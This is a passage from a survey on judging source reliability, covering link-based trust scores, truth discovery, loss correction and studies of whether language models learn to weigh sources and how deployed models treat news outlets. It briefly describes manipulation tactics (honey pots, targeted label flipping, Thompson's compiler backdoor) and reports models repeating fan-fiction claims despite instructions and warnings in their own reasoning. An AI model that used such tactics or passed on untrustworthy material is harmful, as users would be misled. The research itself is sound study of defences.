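The last column uses a fix that Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (2008). They picture a reader who follows links at random and, with probability 0.15 at each step, restarts at a page chosen according to *d*. PageRank and TrustRank measure how much of the time the reader spends on each page, so two pages can both raise their scores by linking to each other. Hopcroft and Sheldon instead measure the chance that the reader reaches a page at least once before restarting. A page's own links don't affect this chance, since the reader follows them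 only after arriving. If all restarts are at checked pages, adding fake pages doesn't help either. S1 then scores the same as C, which seems about right given that B endorsed them equally. B's mistake still affects the scores, and no formula could detect it from the links alone.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They took the 25,000 sites with the best outward reach and removed any not listed in a major web directory, because spammers had copied an entire directory to attract links. Gyöngyi then inspected 1,250 of the roughly 7,900 sites left and accepted 178 as the trusted core. An identifiable organisation, such as a university or company, ran each of these sites, which made the site less likely to deteriorate.

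To test the results, he classified a separate sample, weighted towards prominent sites, in which 613 usable sites were good and 135 were spam. The team divided the ranking into twenty groups, with fewer sites in the higher ones. TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually no spam, whereas almost a fifth of the sites in PageRank's second group were spam. Further down, TrustRank was much less effective at separating good sites from spam. Among the sampled sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and 45% of the good sites ranked below those groups. A low score may mean only that no sites near the core link to a site. More than 13 million sites scored zero, whatever their quality, because they had no incoming links.

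The method relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. That is plausible for spam, because an honest author has little reason to link to a page of repeated keywords. It is much less plausible for falsehood, since a careful newspaper may link to a minister's misleading press release to discuss it, and a historian may cite a mistaken book in good faith. TrustRank's 178 sites were also tested for spam and stable ownership, not for accuracy.

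EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, applies nearly the same formula to file-sharing networks. Instead of hyperlinks, it uses participants' ratings of each other, based on how many good and bad files they have received. The equivalent of the checked pages is a group of *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's founders, who receive a fixed share of the trust in every round. Stannat and colleagues say that EigenTrust cannot count as fully distributed because it relies on these peers. A record of good files is better evidence than a hyperlink, but it doesn't show that a participant rates others honestly. Someone who supplies good files for months can still give high ratings to accomplices who don't.

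### Judging sources by what they contain

A program can judge how far to trust a site without using links if it can compare the site's statements with known facts. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google, took this approach. Extraction programs read web pages and turned sentences into three-part facts, such as a person, the relation "nationality" and a country. The system then ran a version of the truth-discovery loop on these facts.

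The main difficulty was that extraction programs make many mistakes of their own. If a page states that someone was born in Honolulu and grew up in Jakarta, a program may record Jakarta as the birthplace, and the site would be marked down for the program's error. The system therefore estimated the probability that the page contained each extracted fact and the probability that the fact was true. It then averaged the second probability across facts, using the first as a weight. Suppose one fact is certainly on the page and is 90% likely to be true, while another has a 10% chance of being on the page and a 5% chance of being true. A plain average puts the site's accuracy at 47.5%, but the weighted average is about 82%.

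One version set its starting estimates by comparing the extracted facts with Freebase, a large database that volunteers had helped to build. Freebase was then the trusted core, and a site could earn trust even if no other site linked to it.

Dong's team applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million web pages. The scores correlated only weakly with PageRank. Of fifteen popular gossip sites, fourteen were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all fifteen were in the bottom half by accuracy score. The team also inspected 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the other 15 scored high because of trivial facts, such as the language of the films on a site about Hindi cinema.

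A dishonest site owner could do this on purpose by copying ten thousand correct birthdays from an encyclopedia, which takes almost no effort. The site would then receive an excellent score, which would make its false claims about a medicine seem more credible. TrustRank has the same weakness. Spammers can build what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a *honey pot*, a set of useful pages that attracts legitimate links and passes the credit on to spam.

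A trusted core can also be used to learn *how* the other data goes wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method, a form of *loss correction*, in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*. The setting is a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples, when most of the example labels are suspect. Take film reviews that should carry the label "positive" or "negative". The method first trains a classifier on the suspect labels, errors included. It then runs this classifier on a few reviews whose true labels are known and averages its predictions for each true label. If positive reviews come out as "negative" 80% of the time, and negative ones as "positive" 80% of the time, the estimated corruption is

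$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each row is a true label and each column the label that the suspect data would give it. A second classifier then learns to predict the true label. For suspect examples, the training program passes its predictions through *C* before comparing them with the label on file, so a "negative" label pushes the classifier towards "positive". This is the case of a source that is right 20% of the time and still useful, and the trusted reviews are what rule out the mirror image.

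Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on standard collections of images and text, with several kinds and strengths of corruption, and reported that it clearly outperformed earlier corrections. They mostly corrupted the labels themselves by fixed rules, which suits a method that assumes the chance of error depends only on the true label. Suppose instead that a company flips the labels on every positive review of one rival's films, and that these are 1% of all positive reviews. The estimated corruption of positive reviews is then about 1%, the correction barely changes anything, and the finished classifier may still learn that the rival's films are bad. Semi-verified learning can handle hostile data of this sort if the checked examples are representative. (The filters that developers train to recognise pages resembling reference texts extend a core more loosely still, by style and subject.)

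### Tests in place of trusted sources

Some claims can be checked without knowing their source. For example, the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how many people endorse it. A Sybil attack, in which one party creates many fake identities, therefore can't make a faulty proof valid. For claims of this kind, a learner can use material from anyone.

Computer code is the most familiar case. A developer runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. This shows that the program works on those inputs, but a program written to pass the test could contain a list of the expected answers and fail on all other inputs. Even well-tested code written in good faith can fail outside the range anyone tried. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, described an error in Java's standard routine for searching a sorted list. The routine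 found the middle of the list by adding two positions and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest number the routine could store. The error had been there for about nine years.

The same search method had appeared in a well-known textbook by Jon Bentley, with a proof that it was correct. The proof treated numbers as unlimited in size, but computers limit how large a number can be. Proof-checking programs such as Lean verify every logical step, so they would catch a gap in the reasoning, but they cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant to prove. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, a convention that keeps the system simple. A theorem that involves division may therefore differ from what a reader takes it to mean, so somebody has to compare the formal statement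 with the intended one.

Forecasts can be checked against what happens. Loiseau describes the Brier score, in one version of which a forecaster who gives sunshine a probability *p* receives 1 − (1 − *p*)² points if the day is sunny and 1 − *p*² if it rains. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects 0.79 points for reporting 70% and only 0.70 for claiming certainty, and honest reporting gives the highest expected score. The scheme needs an outcome that becomes public. Without one, raters can only be compared with each other, and Loiseau notes that under a standard scheme of this type, always reporting "good" is stable if everyone does it, just as honest reporting is. With the probabilities in his example, raters even score higher by all reporting "good" than by all being honest.

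Most of what people know about the past cannot be checked with such tests. Nobody can rerun a meeting between two ministers in 1987 to find out what they agreed. Physical evidence and language can expose some false accounts. In 1440, for example, Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant of power to the pope, used words from a much later time. But a document written in the right century could still contain lies. Much everyday testimony, such as where a witness spent the evening or whether a treatment relieved the pain, is no easier to test. A learner may believe a source on such matters because the source did well on testable ones, but this again extends trust by analogy, and a source that knows which claims are testable can be careful with only those.

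We also need a reason to trust the test. A weather forecast is checked against a thermometer that somebody calibrated, and an election forecast against a count that officials announced, so the score is only as reliable as the thermometer or the count. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more unsettling example in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler, the program that translates human-readable code into machine instructions, secretly added a hidden entrance to the program that checks passwords. It also detected when it was translating a new version of itself and made that version do the same. Someone could then read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong, because the fault was in the machine instructions of the compiler that translated it.

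## Do language models learn to weigh sources during training?

TrustRank, EigenTrust and Knowledge-Based Trust each calculate a score for every source. Ordinary language model training has no such step. It only reduces a penalty (the *loss*) of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that comes next. The loss is the same whether the model gives 90% to the next word of a popular myth or to the next word of an encyclopedia entry.

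Language models nevertheless give the right answer to many questions on which their training data disagrees. Two quite different effects could produce this.

The simpler explanation is that errors differ from one another. Suppose ten pages give the year a bridge opened. Four correctly give 1912, and the other six each give a different wrong year. A model that reproduces these frequencies puts 40% on 1912 and 10% on each wrong year. Its most probable answer is correct, even though the model gives the correct year no extra weight and puts 60% on errors.

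The other effect would be a real preference for correct answers. A model that has learned the rule for multiplication can predict thousands of correct answers, but it has to memorise random mistakes one by one because they follow no rule. If rules are easier to learn than lists of mistakes, the model should give correct answers a higher probability than their frequency in the data. This advantage should disappear if the mistakes follow a rule of their own.

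### Measuring a preference for correct answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the two effects. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, with all the errors for each type of problem following a single false rule. He then trained small models from scratch on each version.

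Earlier work usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer and counted how often the model found the correct one more probable. Scattered errors inflate that count. If a model puts 50% on the correct solution and spreads the other 50% evenly over twelve possible wrong ones, each wrong one gets about 4%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model has only matched the frequencies in its data. Krestnikov instead added up the probability of every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced:

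$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the error can take. The table lists his results by number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats one wrong solution | Random errors: share of correct solution | One false rule: share of correct solution |
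|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the false solution contained random errors. This is a modest preference, much smaller than the older comparison suggests. When the false solution followed a consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference between the two. The figures in the last column fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. The 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3% on problems whose solutions were equal in length.

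The low shares in the first rows do not mean that tiny models prefer errors. On a related set of problems with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters still put about a third of the probability on wrong answers it had never seen. A model with 86 million parameters put 0.3% on such answers.

False arithmetic that follows one rule fits the incorrect examples as well as true arithmetic fits the correct ones, so the model favours whichever is more frequent. When these coherent errors outnumbered the correct solutions by 3 to 2, the model assigned the false solution a higher probability for 72% of problems, and at 4 to 1 it did so for 90%. Random errors were less damaging. With four of them for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

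Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper. The first was that models prefer the truth more strongly when a false system takes longer to describe. In one experiment, he had replaced a single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, and the share of comparisons that the correct solution won rose from 47% to 79%. Its share of the probability hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%), so the rise came from splitting the errors between two forms. The second claim was that coherent errors do better than the truth, but their advantage turned out to be an effect of length. The third was that models of every size prefer the truth.

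A newer experiment, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggests that what matters is whether errors are predictable. Each problem had about seventeen possible wrong answers, and the training data contained one of them. When Krestnikov's program picked the wrong answer at random, the correct answer's share was between 54% and 57%. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn to use, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer selected by the rule. The drop could mean that the models moved towards the rule's wrong answers or only that they became less sure of the right one, and the saved results are not enough to tell which.

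One result does not fit. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, the correct solution received more probability than the false one. Its share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

This is one person's preprint about mathematical exercises. The preference against random errors may also depend on the model's design, because a 413-million-parameter model of an older type barely showed it (51.2%). Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied text. The result for coherent errors did carry over to ordinary prose in one test. He changed names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and mixed the altered paragraphs with genuine ones in equal parts.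 The models did not favour the genuine version.

### How a preference between sources forms

Nothing in Krestnikov's exercises indicated where a solution came from. Real documents usually contain some clue to their source, if only in their style and spelling, and a model could use that clue if it helps predict other text.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. Five short biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. The team fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to plain statements of the two versions of each fact. Since both versions were equally common, a model without a preference should favour each style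 half the time.

Models favored facts from newspaper-style biographies over facts in the style of social media 60.7% of the time, and over facts in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time. They favored newspaper style and scientific style about equally. They favored correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. The rates varied widely by kind of fact. Models favored newspaper style over social media style for 77.6% of birth dates but only 52.5% of employers, which is close to chance.

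The model might just have been matching the plain style of the test statements, so the team rewrote them in the style of a novel. The model still preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 64.8% of the time. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese models tested in Chinese, and ranged from 57% to 77%. Within one family of models, the preference grew with model size.

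The preference must have come from pretraining, since the fine-tuning data treated both styles alike. Li and colleagues proposed that models learn which features of a text go with agreement between that text and the rest of the data. They tested the idea by creating preferences of their own:

1. They invented two groups of newspaper names, A and B, and started some biographies with "According to" and one of these names.
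2. For some people, an A newspaper and a B newspaper gave conflicting facts, and ten further biographies without any newspaper name took sides. In the most lopsided version, nine agreed with A and one with B.
3. For the remaining people, there was one biography from an A newspaper and a conflicting one from a B newspaper, with nothing else to support either.
4. After training on everything together, they measured which version of the unsupported facts the model preferred.

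When support was split five to five, the model had almost no preference. As the split became more uneven, it increasingly favoured the newspapers that agreed with the majority, including on people for whom there was no majority. The same happened when all the biographies cited a single newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The model could therefore learn to recognise a source by a fairly abstract sign, as well as by name.

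The team also removed the preference for newspapers that the models had learned in pretraining by balancing the support behind newspaper style and novel style. When nine in ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels, the models came to prefer the novels instead.

These results all come from fine-tuning on artificial biographies. The team lacked the resources to repeat the experiments in pretraining, so the explanation of where the original preference came from remains a hypothesis, though the reversal makes it plausible.

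### Learning more from a reliable tag

In that experiment the model learned about the newspapers and from them at the same time. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated these two kinds of learning in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), first circulated in 2023. They mainly used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available model.

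Researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, or aliases. The first stage of fine-tuning used two kinds of text: questions and answers about the person behind an alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and definitions stating who the alias was, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. One tag always came with definitions that fitted the questions and answers, and another always came with definitions that did not. For example, a definition with the second tag might assign an alias to Socrates when the answers described someone who lived in Britain. Both tags were random strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them beforehand.

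The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. A third of them had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. Training included no questions about the people behind these aliases. The researchers then asked such questions and marked the answers as though every new definition were true. The model did better on aliases defined with the reliable tag than on those defined with the unreliable tag.

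The difference was small but consistent over twenty repetitions. It is surprising because nothing in the second stage rewarded it. The model's loss was practically the same on both kinds of definition, but those with the reliable tag had more influence on its answers to other questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second without anyone designing it to do so.

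They also varied how dependable the tags were. When each tag came with correct definitions half the time, the tag made no difference. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people and the unreliable one wrong for 95%, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the former and supported the latter.

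The effect first became noticeable in Pythia at 1 billion parameters and grew in larger versions. This may be partly because the task depends on background knowledge. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition is wrong. In a simpler task with numbers, which needed no such knowledge, a much smaller model trained from scratch showed a weak form of the effect. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and in an image classifier.

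One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on aliases with the new tag from the second stage than on those with the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust one tag and distrust the other, its performance on the new tag should have fallen between the two. If it had learned only distrust, it should have done equally well on the new and reliable tags. The researchers have no explanation for the result. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on the reliable tag than on the new one.

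The paper offers two possible mechanisms for the main effect. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. During the first stage, the push from a reliable definition may come to align closely with the push from the matching questions and answers, so that learning a new definition with the reliable tag also changes the answers. Measurements supported this, showing that the two directions were closer for the reliable tag, even for people the model had not yet trained on. Alternatively, the model may store definitions from the two tags in different ways and learn to retrieve mainly those from the reliable one.

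The researchers also tested whether the model remembered its sources. They trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal state as it answered a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The classifier failed when definitions used the usual word order, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. In the usual order, the tag had apparently influenced how much the model learned without leaving a record that the model used later. If large models behave like this too, a developer who discovers that a source was fraudulent can't simply tell the trained model to disregard what it learned from that source.

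### Labels on pretraining documents

Fine-tuning is a small part of training, and researchers chose these tags to be easy to learn. In pretraining, the nearest equivalent is a *source label*, text attached to a document to identify where it came from, such as a web domain.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied labels while measuring how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models from scratch on artificial biographies and calculated how many bits of information the models stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, a model could store about one bit per parameter. They then mixed in junk data until the useful biographies made up only one eighth of the text. The junk consisted of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that most of them appeared once or never.

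Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits of useful knowledge instead of about 100 million. Longer training reduced the loss to threefold when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and to 1.3-fold when it appeared 1,000 times. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the model had nothing more to memorise after learning it once.

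Adding one special marker to the start of every useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. Nobody told the model what the marker meant, so it had to learn that only facts after the marker recurred. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to web pages would have a similar effect, but their experiments used a single marker that separated useful text from junk perfectly. The junk was also no less true than the useful text, only rarer, so the experiments tested whether the model could learn which text was worth remembering. A label that helps a model remember recurring facts would also help it remember recurring false claims.

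In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used real web domains as labels. Each document began with its domain for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work without labels, because a model trained only on labelled text did much worse without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion word fragments, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained in the usual way averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion fragments to reach 56.7%. The team found gains at four model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, but had the resources for only one training run per comparison.

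Those gains came from labels that grouped related documents, and they do not show that the model learned which sources are reliable. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a meaningless string, using the same string every time for the same site, the average remained 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%. The team suggests that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or that it may just organise its knowledge better without identifying which groups are good.

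The model did learn that sites differ. When Gao and colleagues put the address of Fact Monster, a trivia website, in front of common-sense questions, it answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that suited the subject of a test also raised scores slightly. A model's answers can therefore depend on how a web address sounds, which an owner can choose freely. Replacing addresses with meaningless strings would stop owners from exploiting this, and in this experiment it did not lower average performance.

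Later studies in 2025 found narrower benefits:

- Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion word fragments. Adding full web addresses raised the average on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8% when each question came with five worked examples, but made almost no difference without examples. They could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because they used different data and tests.
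- *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels speed up training and coarse ones do not. Detailed topic labels helped as well as web addresses, and combining two helpful kinds of label brought no further gain.
- Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can do harm. They generated artificial sentences from 32 combinations of grammatical rules and labelled half of the training sentences with the combination used. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence to complete. From five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. From 25 symbols, the two were about equal.

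A model with labels in its training data probably fails on short openings because it relies on the labels to identify the kind of text. A short opening without a label gives it little other information. Many questions people type into a chatbot are short and unlabelled, though the chatbot's later training might well fix the problem.

Fan and colleagues also tested something close to an explicit rating of each document. A classifier had scored the documents in their data from 0 to 5 for educational value. Putting the score at the start of each document brought no clear benefit, and adding it to the web address removed the benefit of using the address alone. These results are weak evidence against trust ratings in general, because the scores measured educational value rather than accuracy, and the dataset's makers had already used such scores to discard low-rated pages.

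Large models have also been trained with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion of its parameters at a time. During pretraining, its developers put each document's type, language, domain and source before its text. They say they did this for efficiency, because a label reduces uncertainty about what comes next.

The pretraining experiments by Gao, Fan, Higuchi and their colleagues measured average performance. They did not test which of two labelled sources the model's answers agreed with when the sources disagreed about a fact, so the direct evidence on that question still comes from fine-tuning.

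### When the rest of the data is wrong

The people in Li and colleagues' biographies did not exist, so none of the newspapers could be right or wrong about them. The model still came to prefer one group of newspapers, because other biographies agreed with that group's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise counted a definition as reliable if it fitted the answers elsewhere in the training data. In both cases, the models learned which sources agree with the rest of the data.

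Agreement with the rest of the data is a good guide to truth if that data is mostly right or its errors are scattered. Newspapers probably gained their advantage over social media this way during pretraining, because their dates and places tend to match those in other documents. Agreement fails as a guide when most of the data shares a mistake. In the early 1980s, for example, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most of them to a bacterium. In the medical literature of 1984, Marshall and Warren's reports contradicted nearly everything else on the subject. A model trained on that literature would have learned to discount them, if it learned anything about their reliability from the disagreement.

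Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can support each other across thousands of pages. Using a larger model does not obviously prevent this. The preference for formal style and the effect of reliable tags both grew with size, and larger models should be better at detecting which sources agree, whether or not those sources are correct. Krestnikov's largest models, at 3.08 billion parameters, showed as little preference between true arithmetic and a consistent false rule as his smaller ones did.

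Developers can, however, change the rest of the data. The questions and answers in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage worked like a trusted core. The model compared each tag's definitions with them, then carried the result over to definitions it could not check. If people had verified those answers, the model's trust in each tag would have been based on verified facts. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on carefully prepared data, as a reliable source, could help against misinformation.

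Such a method would be as vulnerable to honey pots as TrustRank, since a source could be accurate only on questions the verified answers cover. The experiment with 95% dependable tags suggests that a model could learn a well-reputed source's false statements even where verified answers show them to be false.

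## How well do finished models judge the sources they read?

When a chatbot searches the web, the model has to determine how much each page should change its answer. It may have no information about some of the sites beyond their names, and the pages may contradict what it learned in training.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a test of this called Learn2Discern. It has three steps:

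1. Ask the model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984.
2. Tell the model that a particular news site gives a certain figure, and ask what it thinks now.
3. Record how far the answer moved.

The figure attributed to the site was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The team used a score that combines several existing ratings of news sites to choose 132 real sites, 22 for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. They varied sites and figures independently, so a reliable site was no more likely than an unreliable one to be paired with the true figure.

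Nearly 670,000 trials covered thirteen models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, smaller versions of the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The newest of these, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so the results do not cover the stronger models released in 2026.

Ashkinaze and colleagues judged the models by three standards, which they call axioms. In their survey of 299 American users of language models, a majority agreed with each standard.

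- A model should move further for a more reliable source than for a less reliable one.
- A model should move further when the claim is closer to the truth than its own first answer.
- A model whose first answer is right should keep it.

Suppose the true figure is 40 and the model first answers 30. Accepting a claim of 40 would remove an error of 10, while accepting a claim of 80 would raise the error to 40. The model doesn't have the true figure, so it can meet the second standard only by judging which claims are plausible.

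On the first standard, every model was close to chance. In comparisons with the same question and multiplier, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time. On the second, the rate ranged from 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 55% for GPT-5. Models were better at keeping correct answers when the claim was wrong, with rates from 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 92% for GPT-5.

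The size of the shift had a rank correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. The correlation with popularity was about twice as large, but it still accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in rank.

Larger and newer models were better at judging claims and at keeping correct answers, but no better at judging sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible figure, but that judging a site requires knowledge about that site, which training may not supply.

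Models also made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where their first answers were most accurate, so looking things up may help least where those answers are least accurate. Their first answers were much better for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries.

A model's answers might reasonably reflect doubt that a careful newspaper printed a figure three times too high, or that the user quoted it correctly. To test this, the team told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had confirmed what the site said. In another version, they presented the claim as a search snippet. The results were similar, although neither version used a full search system with several competing pages.

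### Recognising a bad source and acting on it

A model could fail the first standard by misjudging sites, or by judging them correctly but not using that judgement in its answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested for both by asking models to rate each site before answering again. The ratings were partly accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the outside reliability scores. The shifts in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.089 with the outside scores, so both failures seem to contribute. The 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings, because a figure that seems implausible to a model could both lower its rating of the site and reduce the shift in its answer.

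Asking for a rating slightly improved source discernment, which had been very low and remained low. Asking the model to check its first answer before changing it helped it keep correct answers. Prompting models to weigh new evidence by the source's reliability, as Bayes' rule would, also made them more sensitive to sources, but they then adjusted too much to new evidence in general and gave up more correct answers.

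In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a wider gap between what models say about sources and how they use them. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction and rambling unsigned texts. In one pair of documents, the encyclopedia article gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

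Each document came with a web address or a note that its source was unknown, and appeared among other documents unrelated to the question. The model had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives error rates for fan fiction, with *Britannica* as the reliable source in the second and third rows.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fan fiction has the answer; the model should decline to answer | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
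| The two sources disagree; the model should give *Britannica*'s figure | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| The model should write a summary without facts from the fan fiction | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

When the encyclopedia and the short story disagreed, OpenAI's o3 nearly always preferred the encyclopedia, but when it had only the short story, it repeated the story's figure almost every time. Declining to answer takes more than ranking two sources, because the model must judge that even the best available source is not good enough. Most of these models hardly ever declined, even when instructed to.

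A warning in a model's reasoning may not carry over to its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning described a fan-fiction document as creative writing that should be used with caution, but its final summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in that story.

Models that reason at length before answering did better overall, but larger models in the same family were not consistently better than smaller ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman also inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into 413 pairs of real news articles. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters version in 24% of cases. In nearly all of these it apparently answered "I don't know", which is a much milder failure than repeating the unreliable version.

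The invented subjects may have made some models look worse at judging sources than they are. Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models occasionally treated the information as possibly fictional, and a model that treats the task as a reading exercise has less reason to consider who wrote the text.

### What a name changes

Source names barely affected the answers in Learn2Discern, but they have a large effect when a model has to choose between articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models on 3,855 news events. For each event, the model had to pick one of three articles, which came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet.

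Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged, the models' choices mostly changed with the names. Right-leaning articles did much better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. The smallest models had much weaker preferences than larger ones from the same developer.

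Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when its name was on a health paper but only 19% when it was on a computer vision paper. IBM's team needed the same kind of distinction for Urban Dictionary.

Other preferences were harder to defend. Models treated a source differently depending on whether its age was given as a founding year or as a number of years. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X. If a model can't reliably match a handle to its owner, it might choose an impostor with a more convincing handle over the real organisation.

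Khan and colleagues don't know where the preferences come from. They counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large pretraining collections, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) found a similar effect in models that read images. They made screenshots of the same news articles under different mastheads and asked the models whether each showed "a credible, trustworthy news source". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the relative probability of "yes" over "no" was about 99.8% with the *New York Times* masthead and 1% with that of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The model's ranking of eight outlets agreed well with professional ratings (rank correlation 0.88), although it rated the *Daily Mail* too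 highly. The logo alone produced much the same ranking.

By the study's measure, the outlet's name mattered about 1.8 times as much as signs of good or bad sourcing in the article. But the models were asked about the news source, so the name was highly relevant. A model that rates the *New York Times* as trustworthy when shown a badly sourced article under its name has not necessarily accepted the article's claims.

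These results are compatible with Learn2Discern if models use what they know about outlets mainly when the prompt mentions source quality. Users who ask for a figure seldom mention it.

### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

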